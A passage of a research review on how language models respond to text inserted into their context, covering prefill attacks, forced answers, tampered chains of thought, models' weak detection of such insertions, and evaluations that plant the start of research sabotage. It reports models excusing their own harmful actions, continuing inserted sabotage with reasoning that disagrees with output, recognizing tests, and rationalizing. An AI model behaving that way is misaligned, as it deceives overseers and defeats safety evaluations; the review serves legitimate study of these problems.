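Yang and Jia also trained probes on activations from unrelated true and false answers. The resulting score, which they call the model's belief, was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Shifting the activations at the answer's last token towards "false" made the models retract over 70 percent of all answers, while shifting them towards "true" reduced retractions almost to zero.

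So the models mostly don't seem to be defending answers that they register as false at that moment. But the intervention didn't make them better at judging their answers, because the 70 percent includes correct ones. It also changed how often they kept writing after an answer. In the first set, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after its answer in 74 percent of cases, neither defending nor reconsidering it, and the shift towards "false" reduced this to 0.2 percent.

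### Keeping an answer when advice disagrees

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how models respond to disagreement. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced the answer with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was left blank, and it stated the adviser's accuracy. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could set this accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. Gemma then gave a final answer.

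The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first, including in two follow-up experiments.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

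Seeing its own answer made Gemma less likely to change it and raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people. The bias disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model, so the answer's presence in the context can't fully explain it. The researchers attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. It could also come from an inference about the speaker, since an assistant that has just said "b" will probably say it again, while another model's "b" is weaker evidence of what this one will say. The prompt's wording may have contributed too, because it told the model that it could change its answer if it wanted, which makes keeping a visible answer the default.

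Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. If p is its confidence in its first answer and q the adviser's accuracy, its confidence after opposing advice should be

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the formula gives 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 percent, a fall of 17 points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the formula gives. At that rate, its confidence in this example would fall 43 points to 37 percent, and it would switch answers. A model can therefore be biased towards its own answer and still give it up too easily.

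In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the inserted answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when its real answer was visible. It usually abandoned the error on a question this easy, but on about a quarter of trials it kept an answer that it would almost never have given itself.

Kumaran and colleagues saw the same bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview. *Kernels of selfhood* (2025) reports a related effect in a different task, in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. The model's stated attitude moved towards the position in the essay, and moved much further when the prompt gave it an apparent choice of which side to argue. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) extends the question to the confidence that models state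 in words.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the reverse, telling models they had made a choice they hadn't. Fifteen models compared two responses, chose the better one and explained why. The next message calmly congratulated them on choosing the other one and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed a response as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same response as clear and directly relevant after being told it had preferred it.

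The models could read their real choice in the conversation, so most of them needed only to notice that the claim contradicted it. Some rejected the claim less reliably when their first reply had given the choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent in that case, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the claim, though six still rejected it almost every time.

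But the models may accept the claim because they defer to the user, not because they are committed to an answer. In a separate condition, Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, and the median model did so 91.4 percent of the time. People do worse when a false claim is their only cue. In the same study, 50 participants noticed only 9 percent of the cases in which Wu secretly swapped the response they had chosen, but unlike the models, they couldn't look back at their choice.

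### Judging the same action in a different place

A model might also defend an action by judging it too leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same actions in different formats, so any change in an action's rating had to come from the format. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contained the action and asked for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and its rating in one reply.

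One task was to fix real software bugs and rate the fixes from 0 to 10 for correctness. The project's own tests showed which fixes worked, so the researchers could calculate how often a working fix received a higher rating than a failing one.

| Where the fix appeared | Model's own fixes | Another model's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| User's message (baseline) | 0.99 | – |
| Previous assistant turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
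| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the same-turn format, the model therefore ranked 11 percent of pairs wrongly, compared with 1 percent in the baseline. Most of this decline in accuracy came from higher ratings for failing fixes. The model distinguished working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly when the same fixes were in a user's message, so it did not simply lack the knowledge to find the faults.

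In another task, the researchers hid comments in the code that led models to write insecure fixes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix when the format presented the fix as the model's own work. (A fivefold rise could mean an increase from 2 to 10 percent or from 15 to 75, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in use.) In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Equally large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Allowing more reasoning before the rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

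Placing another model's fix in the assistant's turn produced little or no leniency, so position alone wasn't enough in this task. Leniency seems to require text that the model would have written itself, as if it partly recognised its own work. But in 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, ratings shifted noticeably even though all the actions came from elsewhere. Tests with inserted text can therefore underestimate how far a model will excuse its own actions, but they don't always miss the bias.

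Tsui found a large blind spot for inserted errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues often found none. But Tsui had models continue from an error without comment, and Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating in a new turn. A model may go along with an inserted error while continuing from it and still judge it accurately when asked.

When the action was in the user's message, telling the model that it or another model had written the action usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues, who found that the bias disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. A label may be able to remove a bias that the conversation has created but not create one by itself. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two labels on the same assistant turn.

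### Making a model accept a word as intended

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's Claude models use their own earlier activations to judge whether they meant to say something. A model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind. The experimenter forces it to say an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asks in the next turn whether it said that on purpose or by accident. Models usually call it an accident.

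Lindsey then adds a direction for the concept of bread to the model's activations on the sentence. He finds this direction by subtraction, much as Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. Adding it changes the model's state before the forced word but leaves the visible text unchanged. The model then accepts "bread" as intended more often.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called the word accidental. Several controls narrow the explanation:

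- Planting a different, random word should have had the same effect if any disturbance made the model more accepting. The effect depended on a match with the forced word.
- Planting the matching concept after the forced word, on the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. A general push towards talking about bread therefore can't explain the result.
- Lindsey also asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the planted concept had not overwritten the text.

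Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones. Lindsey presents the rates as graphs. The success rate of about 20 percent in the same paper comes from a different experiment, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a planted concept after being warned that one might be present. The comparison between models uses the layer and strength that worked best for each model. With 50 trials per setting, picking the best of many settings will make the effect look somewhat larger than it is. But Lindsey measured the effect against whichever control had the lower rate of disavowal, which tends to make it look smaller.

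When a model accepted the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, the model began to explain, recognised that the explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. In another example, the explanation was plausible enough that the model stated it confidently.

### Remembering an intention or inferring one

Lindsey treats a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes, through the model's internal processing instead of text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. The paper doesn't directly show that models do this. The planted concept is good evidence of an internal causal influence because no visible text changes, but it is less clear that the concept is an intention.

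Lindsey suggests that a model could decide whether it meant to say "bread" either by checking its earlier prediction of what it was about to say or by working out again what it would have said after the sentence. Adding the concept of bread to the model's activations on the sentence could affect either method. In the second case, the sentence may seem to suggest bread when the model considers it again. Being able to copy the words doesn't rule this out, since a reader can copy a sentence exactly and still misjudge what it suggests.

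Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, give reason to doubt that models can identify the content of a planted thought. They repeated Lindsey's other experiment, in which the model is told that a thought may have been planted and is asked whether it detects one, rather than the "did you mean to say that" test. They used two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and 821 concepts.

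At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported a planted thought in 53.9 percent of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 13.9 percent. It never reported one in the 30 trials where nothing was planted. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had planted. Wrong guesses came earlier in the response than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is.

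In the opening exchange, the model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". In one experiment, the researchers replaced this with the concept word, such as "Bread". When no concept had been planted, the forced word never led either model to report a planted thought. When the concept had been planted, the forced word raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points for Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. The models evidently used their visible output as a clue to what had happened inside them, as a person reading someone else's transcript might.

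Even the detection result is fragile. With a concept planted at one of the better settings, Qwen reported 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it reported a planted thought in another model as often as in itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At other layers the two rates differed, and an earlier version of the paper took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. The researchers lost confidence in that interpretation when longer prompts about the model itself also produced few reports, since prompt length could have caused the gap. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found, in another setting, that detection depended on the prompt. A model identified planted concepts in 39.9 percent of cases, with 0.8 percent false alarms, when its prompt explained how this could be possible, but planting had almost no effect without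 any explanatory text.

None of this refutes Lindsey's result. A matching word worked and a random one did not, which a signal that only registers something unusual can't explain, so the content of the planted concept must have had some influence. But the model could still be inferring an intention from a sentence whose activations have changed, rather than remembering one. A third-person version of the test could help distinguish the two. The model would read a transcript in which another assistant says "bread", with the concept planted on the sentence as before, and judge whether that assistant meant to say it. If planting raised acceptance just as much, the model would probably be inferring the intention from the altered context. If planting raised acceptance only for the model's own word, memory of an intention would be the better explanation.

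### When a continuation is a rationalization

When a model gives a reason for an answer, that reason may not have existed before the answer. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". With the temperature at zero, the model is in the same state after every run. If the user then raises the temperature and asks for the number, the model may say 7 in one run and 3 in another. The earlier state can't have contained both choices, so at least one of these reports doesn't describe a choice the model had already made. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such a report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason.

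An inserted answer avoids part of this problem because the experimenter knows that the model's reasons didn't produce it. But a reason given after an inserted answer isn't necessarily a rationalization. If someone forces the correct answer, 51, and the model adds that 30 + 21 = 51, the model would have given that reason anyway. To call a reason a rationalization, researchers need to show that without the insertion, the model rarely reaches the answer or offers that reason.

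They also need to show that the reason depends on the answer. The simplest way is to force opposite answers to the same question. If the model argues for "yes" after a forced "yes" and just as confidently for "no" after a forced "no", it is fitting its reasons to the answer. As with the 54, the inserted text should end with a full stop, and nobody should ask the model for a reason.

A rationalization can consist entirely of true statements, which makes it harder to identify than one that gives false reasons. For choices between options with several features, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the feature that a model says mattered most with its pattern of choices. The same comparison after a forced choice could show whether the model cites what normally guides its decisions or whatever happens to favour the option it was given.

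To say that a model knowingly defends a falsehood, researchers need evidence that it represents the claim as false while writing it. Yang and Jia's probes suggest that it often does not. To say that a model defends an answer because the answer is its own, they need to show that the defence weakens when the answer appears to come from another author.

By these standards, snowballing is strong evidence that models produce false reasons to fit an answer, but the study didn't force the opposite answer to the same questions. DeepSeek-V3 did reverse its reasons in Wu's example, but the user had asked for reasons. The self-preservation statements in the blackmail experiments are weaker evidence, because the model itself chose blackmail. Lindsey's "bread" experiment comes closest to meeting the standards, because the experimenter chose the word and asked only whether the model had meant it. But the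 models invented explanations when the concept was also present in their activations. When it was absent, they usually said they hadn't meant the word.

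## Whether models notice that text was inserted

If a model drops an inserted confession to fraud, the continuation doesn't reveal whether the model detected that someone else wrote the confession or was just unwilling to say such things. Wang and colleagues therefore based their main experiment on trivial preferences, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony, because safety training gives a model no reason to refuse either answer.

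On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8 percent of opposing insertions into its reasoning, compared with 48.7 percent on trivial questions, but its ability to detect them fell almost to chance. The researchers examined 493 continuations in which it resisted and found essentially none that disowned the inserted text. In one, an inserted answer condemned waking a niece for school. When asked for a final answer, the model approved of waking her and blamed the inserted answer on its own overthinking.

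### Stable preferences, opposed and supported

The trivial set contains 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings. A question was included for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions, and eight models did so on enough questions for the analysis.

The researchers inserted text into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier turn. Some insertions argued against the model's preference, and others argued for it. A model that detects only opinions it doesn't hold should miss the insertions that agree with it. For the main results, the model under test wrote the inserted text itself, in response to a separate prompt that told it which option to favour. A second model checked each insertion, and the researchers dropped any that didn't clearly favour the intended option.

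Opus 4.5 detected about 35 percent of opposing insertions in its reasoning, 35 percent in answer openings and 9 percent in earlier turns. It never disowned text that it had really written. Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of trial in a balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of insertions detected + share of genuine text accepted)

The model detects 35 percent of insertions and correctly claims 100 percent of its own text, so its score, the average of the two, is 67.5 percent (67.6 for inserted reasoning before the rates are rounded). This score is higher than the detection rate, and the model still misses almost two insertions in three. A model that always claimed the text as its own would score 50 percent.

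Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms in this experiment, so it was right whenever it disowned text. When it claimed text as its own, that was much weaker evidence that nothing had been inserted. If half of all transcripts contained an insertion and the model detected 35 percent of those insertions, 39 percent of the transcripts it accepted would still contain one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, detecting 89 percent of opposing insertions in its reasoning and 66 percent in answer openings, with a few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none. The models answered different sets of questions, because each had its own stable preferences, so these figures don't give an exact ranking.

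### How the question changes the answer

In the standard question, the researchers told the model that someone might have tampered with the transcript and required it to answer immediately. Under the strongest prompting the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning. For fabricated earlier turns, letting it reason first or describing the signs of a prefill raised balanced accuracy from near chance to about 70 percent. A question that didn't mention prefill attacks lowered accuracy in every condition. The figures of 9 to 35 percent, which come from one particular question, therefore understate Opus 4.5's ability to detect inserted text.

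Warning the model before it wrote its continuation also raised detection, by 24 to 28 percentage points. But the warning made the model more likely to treat genuine text as inserted. In the earlier-turn condition, Opus 4.5 moved away from its own real answer in 12 percent of trials with the warning, compared with 1 percent without it.

The high detection rate for inserted reasoning warrants caution. For Claude, the text went into an imitation thinking block with a visible tag, which Opus 4.5 rarely writes for a casual question. When the model explained its detections, 97 percent of the explanations cited an odd structure, mostly the visible tag. But the researchers' examples of genuine answers contain the same tag, and the model accepted nearly all genuine text. The tag alone can't have distinguished inserted from genuine text, so the model's stated reason may be incomplete or even a rationalization.

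### Why detection and resistance come apart

The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other when the text argued against its preference.

| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

When the inserted text was the opening of its answer, the model followed about four in five of the insertions that it later flagged. It wrote the continuation before anyone asked about tampering, so it may have realised that the text was foreign only when it considered the question, rather than knowingly going along with it. The unfinished sentence also pushes the model towards one side, whereas after a fabricated earlier turn it can give the answer it prefers.

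A model that resists inserted text can also create the evidence it uses to detect the insertion. In one trial, the inserted reasoning leaned towards saltwater, but the model answered "Freshwater". When asked about tampering, it cited this contradiction, which existed only because it had resisted. Opus 4.5 cited a contradiction of this kind in half of its explanations for detecting a fabricated earlier turn. Even so, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance across all models and conditions was only 0.08.

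Among 596 continuations in which Opus 4.5 resisted, 63 percent contained a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", and 40 percent did not acknowledge the earlier position. About a quarter referred to it openly, but often as the model's own. For example, after an inserted answer in favour of a manicured lawn, the model switched to a wildflower garden and rationalized the inserted answer as its own, saying that its first answer had leaned towards what people conventionally value.

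### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues had four other models rewrite the inserted text in their own styles, without changing the position it argued for, to separate the effect of wording from that of argument. The rewriting multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detecting an insertion by 4.7. If a model detected 10 percent of insertions in its own wording, that increase would bring the rate to 34 percent. The factor was 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds by only 1.7 to 1.8, and the Haiku 4.5 result could be due to chance.

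Resistance showed the reverse pattern. An opposing argument multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 for Opus 4.5 and by at least 6.5 for each of the other models, while a change of style had small effects that varied in direction. Some of the effect of opposing arguments is built into the measure, because a model that ignored every insertion and gave its usual answer would count as resisting all the opposing ones and none of the agreeing ones. Questions on which Opus 4.5 was less consistent give better evidence that preferences drive resistance. The more often it had chosen the same option without an insertion, the more it resisted, but its detection rate hardly changed.

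Gemini 3 Flash is an exception to the detection pattern. A foreign style made no difference to its odds of noticing inserted text, but an opposing argument multiplied them by 3.7. So style is the main cue for the Claude models in this study, but may not be for models in general.

The researchers could also hide the cue by giving the model that wrote the insertions five examples of its ordinary answers to imitate. Detection of inserted reasoning then fell from about 35 to 6 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 89 to 4 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's detection of inserted answer openings and earlier turns fell to zero. The inserted text still supported the option the model had rejected seven times out of seven, but the models almost never detected it from that alone.

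The researchers also rewrote insertions in absurd styles. Gemma 3 27B detected 1 percent of those in capital letters but 96 percent of those in a cutesy internet dialect full of "uwu" and stuttering. It can therefore recognise some foreign text, and its detection rate was near zero in the main experiment because the insertions there were close enough to its own writing. Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 missed more than 90 percent of even the "uwu" versions.

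### A comparison made on demand

Behaviour alone can't show when a model detects that text was inserted. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) examines the internals of Llama-3.1-70B and reports signs of two separate processes.

One appears in the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they measure as entropy:

H = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

A model's entropy is zero when it is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Each of five chat models had lower entropy while reading its own answers than while reading another model's answers to the same questions. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Base models didn't show it. G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but it could occur without the model recognizing who wrote the text. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which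 it gave high probability, and G. and Lindsey also found that such tokens lower even a base model's entropy at later positions.

The other process produces an explicit report. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", and then asked the model whether someone had prefilled the answer. They did the same for other topics, such as sports and chemical elements. In the five cases they analysed, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

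They then replaced the stored information about the user's message that the model could access through attention with that from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the haggis request could make it claim that someone had prefilled its answer.

The swap had this effect even when the answer was already finished. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the request only when it has to report on the answer, which would explain how Opus 4.5 could follow an opening and disown it moments later. Changing only the part of the activations that tracks surprise had no effect, so the explicit report doesn't appear to use the signal behind the lower entropy.

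G. and Lindsey describe this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention, but a simpler reading is that the model only judges whether the answer fits the request. Such a model would also change its verdict after the swap, because "Haggis is" is an odd way to begin an answer about any food but the obvious way to begin one about haggis. Lindsey's experiment with the forced word "bread" also leaves it unclear whether a model remembers an intention or infers one.

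### Changes to a chain of thought

Reasoning models have had more trouble detecting changes to their chains of thought. *Current LLMs Seem to Rarely Detect CoT Tampering* (Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, November 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged edits, though they were more likely to notice those that contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

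*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers modified half of the chains of thought and told the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Most results on two of the three question sets were still this low when the researchers deleted the entire second half of the reasoning. Replacing the whole chain with another model's reasoning on the same problem was about as hard to detect. Without the warning, the models performed at chance.

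In another condition, the models judged chains that a different model had written, some of them edited. If a model could recognize its own style of reasoning, it should have done better on its own chains, but no model did significantly better. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models detect oddities in reasoning in general.

The researchers also told the models that one step had changed and what kind of change it was, then asked them to find it. On one set of exam questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time, but they located deleted or paraphrased steps only a few percent of the time. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from what came before. Such a step resembles a real reasoning error, so the result fits the earlier finding that models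 easily reject irrelevant thoughts but struggle with incorrect ones.

These results look much weaker than those for Claude, but the experiments differ in almost every respect. Wang and colleagues inserted casual prose about preferences, where a writer's voice is easy to recognize. Several of the open models they tested also scored near zero. Napa and colleagues suspect that closed frontier models would do best on their test, but they couldn't check because those models' APIs don't accept prefilled reasoning.

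### Longer transcripts and misleading clues

Wang and colleagues also used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging research. The model under test continued from a late point in the transcript and then said whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 said they were not its own in 88 percent of the transcripts.

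This figure has no accompanying false-alarm rate. A proper control would need transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really did such things, and the researchers say these are hard to obtain.

Ordinary transcripts make controls possible. The researchers collected transcripts of software repairs and everyday chats from six models and asked each model which ones it had written. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for three of the models. The results for each Claude model exclude transcripts written by other Claude models.

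| Model | Repairs, basic question | Repairs, reasoning first | Repairs, signs described | Chats, basic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 52.2 | 76.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 86.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

Opus 4.5 identified its own repairs well but was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Reasoning before answering had helped Opus 4.5 a lot with trivial preferences, but it removed nearly all of the model's advantage on repairs. A stable sense of authorship shouldn't depend this heavily on the task and the wording.

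Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a repair as their own if it had worked than if it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the whole thinking process behind a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful repairs, which is a good reason to distrust a high rate of disowning when there are no controls.

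The researchers' software introduced other clues when it reloaded saved transcripts, sometimes adding a tag with encoded metadata to the end of GPT-5.2's messages. The transcript viewer hid the tag, but the model under test received it as text. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as proof that it hadn't written a message, reasoning that it would not put hidden tracking data in a reply. Removing the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chats, and by 9 points in the opposite direction on repairs, where there were only 47 transcripts. Because the model could use the tags, a correct answer did not necessarily show that it recognised its own work.

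### What models say when nobody asks

In all these experiments, someone raised the possibility of tampering. To see what happens when no one does, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations from public collections with text from another source, then tested 14 models on the same conversations. When asked to rate how suspicious turns were, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini did so 34 percent of the time. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures whether a model can tell that a turn doesn't fit the rest of the conversation.

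When the researchers instead asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1 percent of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced an assistant turn with a passage about a software tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the turn as certainly inserted, but when continuing the conversation, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the software. The instructions told the models to continue naturally, which may have discouraged comment. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, likewise found that the ability to notice inserted text was inconsistent and rarely appeared spontaneously.

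A model may also fail to mention inserted text when it explains its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed hints in the reasoning of three models, and the hints reliably changed the models' answers. When asked to explain the change, the models overwhelmingly failed to mention the hints.

In the most intrusive test, *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as soon as the model generated it. The share of replies that remarked on an out-of-place word ranged from 1 to 46 percent across 19 open-weight models. Fewer than 0.1 percent of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that did comment tended to give a made-up, innocent cause, such as the model trying to be playful or a typo in the user's question.

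All 19 models became less certain about the tokens that followed a swap. Cetoli interprets this as the models registering the interference internally, but any text predictor should become less certain after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote it. The test also made explicit reports difficult, because the software kept replacing "the" even when the model was writing about the problem. Qwen2.5-32B, whose answer had "lantern" in place of "the", got as far as writing "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

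## Using inserted text to test and monitor models

Before releasing a model, developers want to know whether it would ever sabotage its users' work. Ordinary testing may never catch sabotage that happens very rarely. An evaluator can instead insert text in which the model has already begun the sabotage and see what it does next.

### Tests that wait for misconduct

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested four models without inserting any misconduct: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It used an extended version of Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and making up the results of the commands that the tested model runs. In each scenario, the tested model was a research assistant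 inside an AI company, with a task such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. Sometimes the model to be changed was the tested model itself. The tested model could sabotage the research by doing the work badly.

An automated judge flagged a few conversations as sabotage, but the researchers read some of them and found only false alarms. They concluded that none of the four models had sabotaged the research. Such a result puts an upper bound on how often a model is likely to misbehave, but it doesn't show that the model never does. After 1,000 independent trials with no sabotage, a true rate of 0.3 percent would still be plausible, because a model with that rate would commit no sabotage in 1,000 trials about 5 percent of the time.

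The models may also have behaved well because they recognised the test. To make the simulation realistic, Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then ran tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code through the simulation and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But all the models they tested this way could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive, which more realistic software can't fix.

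The evaluator model could also rewind a conversation and try again, for example after the tested model had refused or mentioned a test. Suppose a model mentions being tested in its first two attempts but not in the third. Its rate of test awareness is zero if researchers count only the last attempt, two thirds if they average over attempts, and one if they count any mention. Souly and colleagues measured all three. Averaging over attempts, they found that the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning, and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5 percent.

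### Starting after the misconduct has begun

The chance that a model carries out sabotage over several steps is

P(sabotage) = P(start) × P(continue | start)

If a model starts a behavior in one task out of 10,000, an evaluator needs about a million tasks to observe 100 starts. Writing the start into the transcript lets the evaluator observe what the model does next in every trial, but not how often it starts on its own.

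An external tester used this method on Claude Mythos Preview. Each transcript already contained small actions that compromised the research, and the tester measured how often the model actively continued them. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the safety and capabilities report that accompanies its release.

| Model | Continued the misconduct | Reasoning and output disagreed, when it continued | Mentioned a possible test |
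|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% | 65% | 2.2% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% | 3.9% |

In tests without inserted misconduct, Mythos Preview never compromised the research. The continuation test therefore revealed a weakness that the other tests had missed.

The models differ much more when the third column is taken into account. If both percentages come from the same set of trials, the earlier version of Mythos Preview continued the misconduct with reasoning that didn't match its output in about 8 percent of all trials, compared with 0.15 percent for Opus 4.6. The figure for Opus 4.6 must be based on very few cases, since 1,000 trials would produce only 30 continuations and one or two mismatches.

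The tester warned that models might never encounter such a context in real use, because they would first have to start compromising the research themselves. The 7 percent continuation rate could also be wrong for a model that did start. It could be too low, because whatever led the model to start might also make it more likely to continue. It could be too high if the inserted text introduces a course of action the model would never have considered.

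A low continuation rate doesn't mean that a model deals with the problem. The model might leave the earlier damage in place and carry on with the task without telling anyone. The tester's stated aim was to learn whether models would report and fix the problem, so how often they report it should be measured separately.

Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considered it a fairly narrow weakness, since the model had improved at resisting inserted text on subjects such as weapons. The company also measures susceptibility to inserted turns in its own audits, where an investigator model makes up harmful assistant turns and a judge scores what the tested model does next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports slightly more susceptibility than for Claude Opus 5 but less than for Claude Mythos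 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The investigator chooses when and what to insert, so the models did not all face the same insertions. If it uses harsher insertions when a model resists milder ones, the scores will understate the differences between models.

### Real transcripts as starting points

Evaluators can use real conversations instead of inventing misconduct. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before the destructive action, sampled one new action from the model being tested, and had a judge decide whether that action was destructive.

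Even from these starting points, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 behaved destructively less than half the time. The company chose the sessions because something had gone wrong, so some of the original actions were probably chance results that the same model would seldom repeat.

Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on sessions from either model, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced them. There are at least two reasons to expect this. One model's transcripts are off-policy for another, and selecting sessions where one model failed favours a model that fails in different places. If models A and B each failed in ten situations out of 100, with no overlap, a test built from A's failures would make B look perfect. Using sessions from both models, as Anthropic did, makes this bias visible but doesn't remove it, because a third model could have weaknesses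 that neither set covers.

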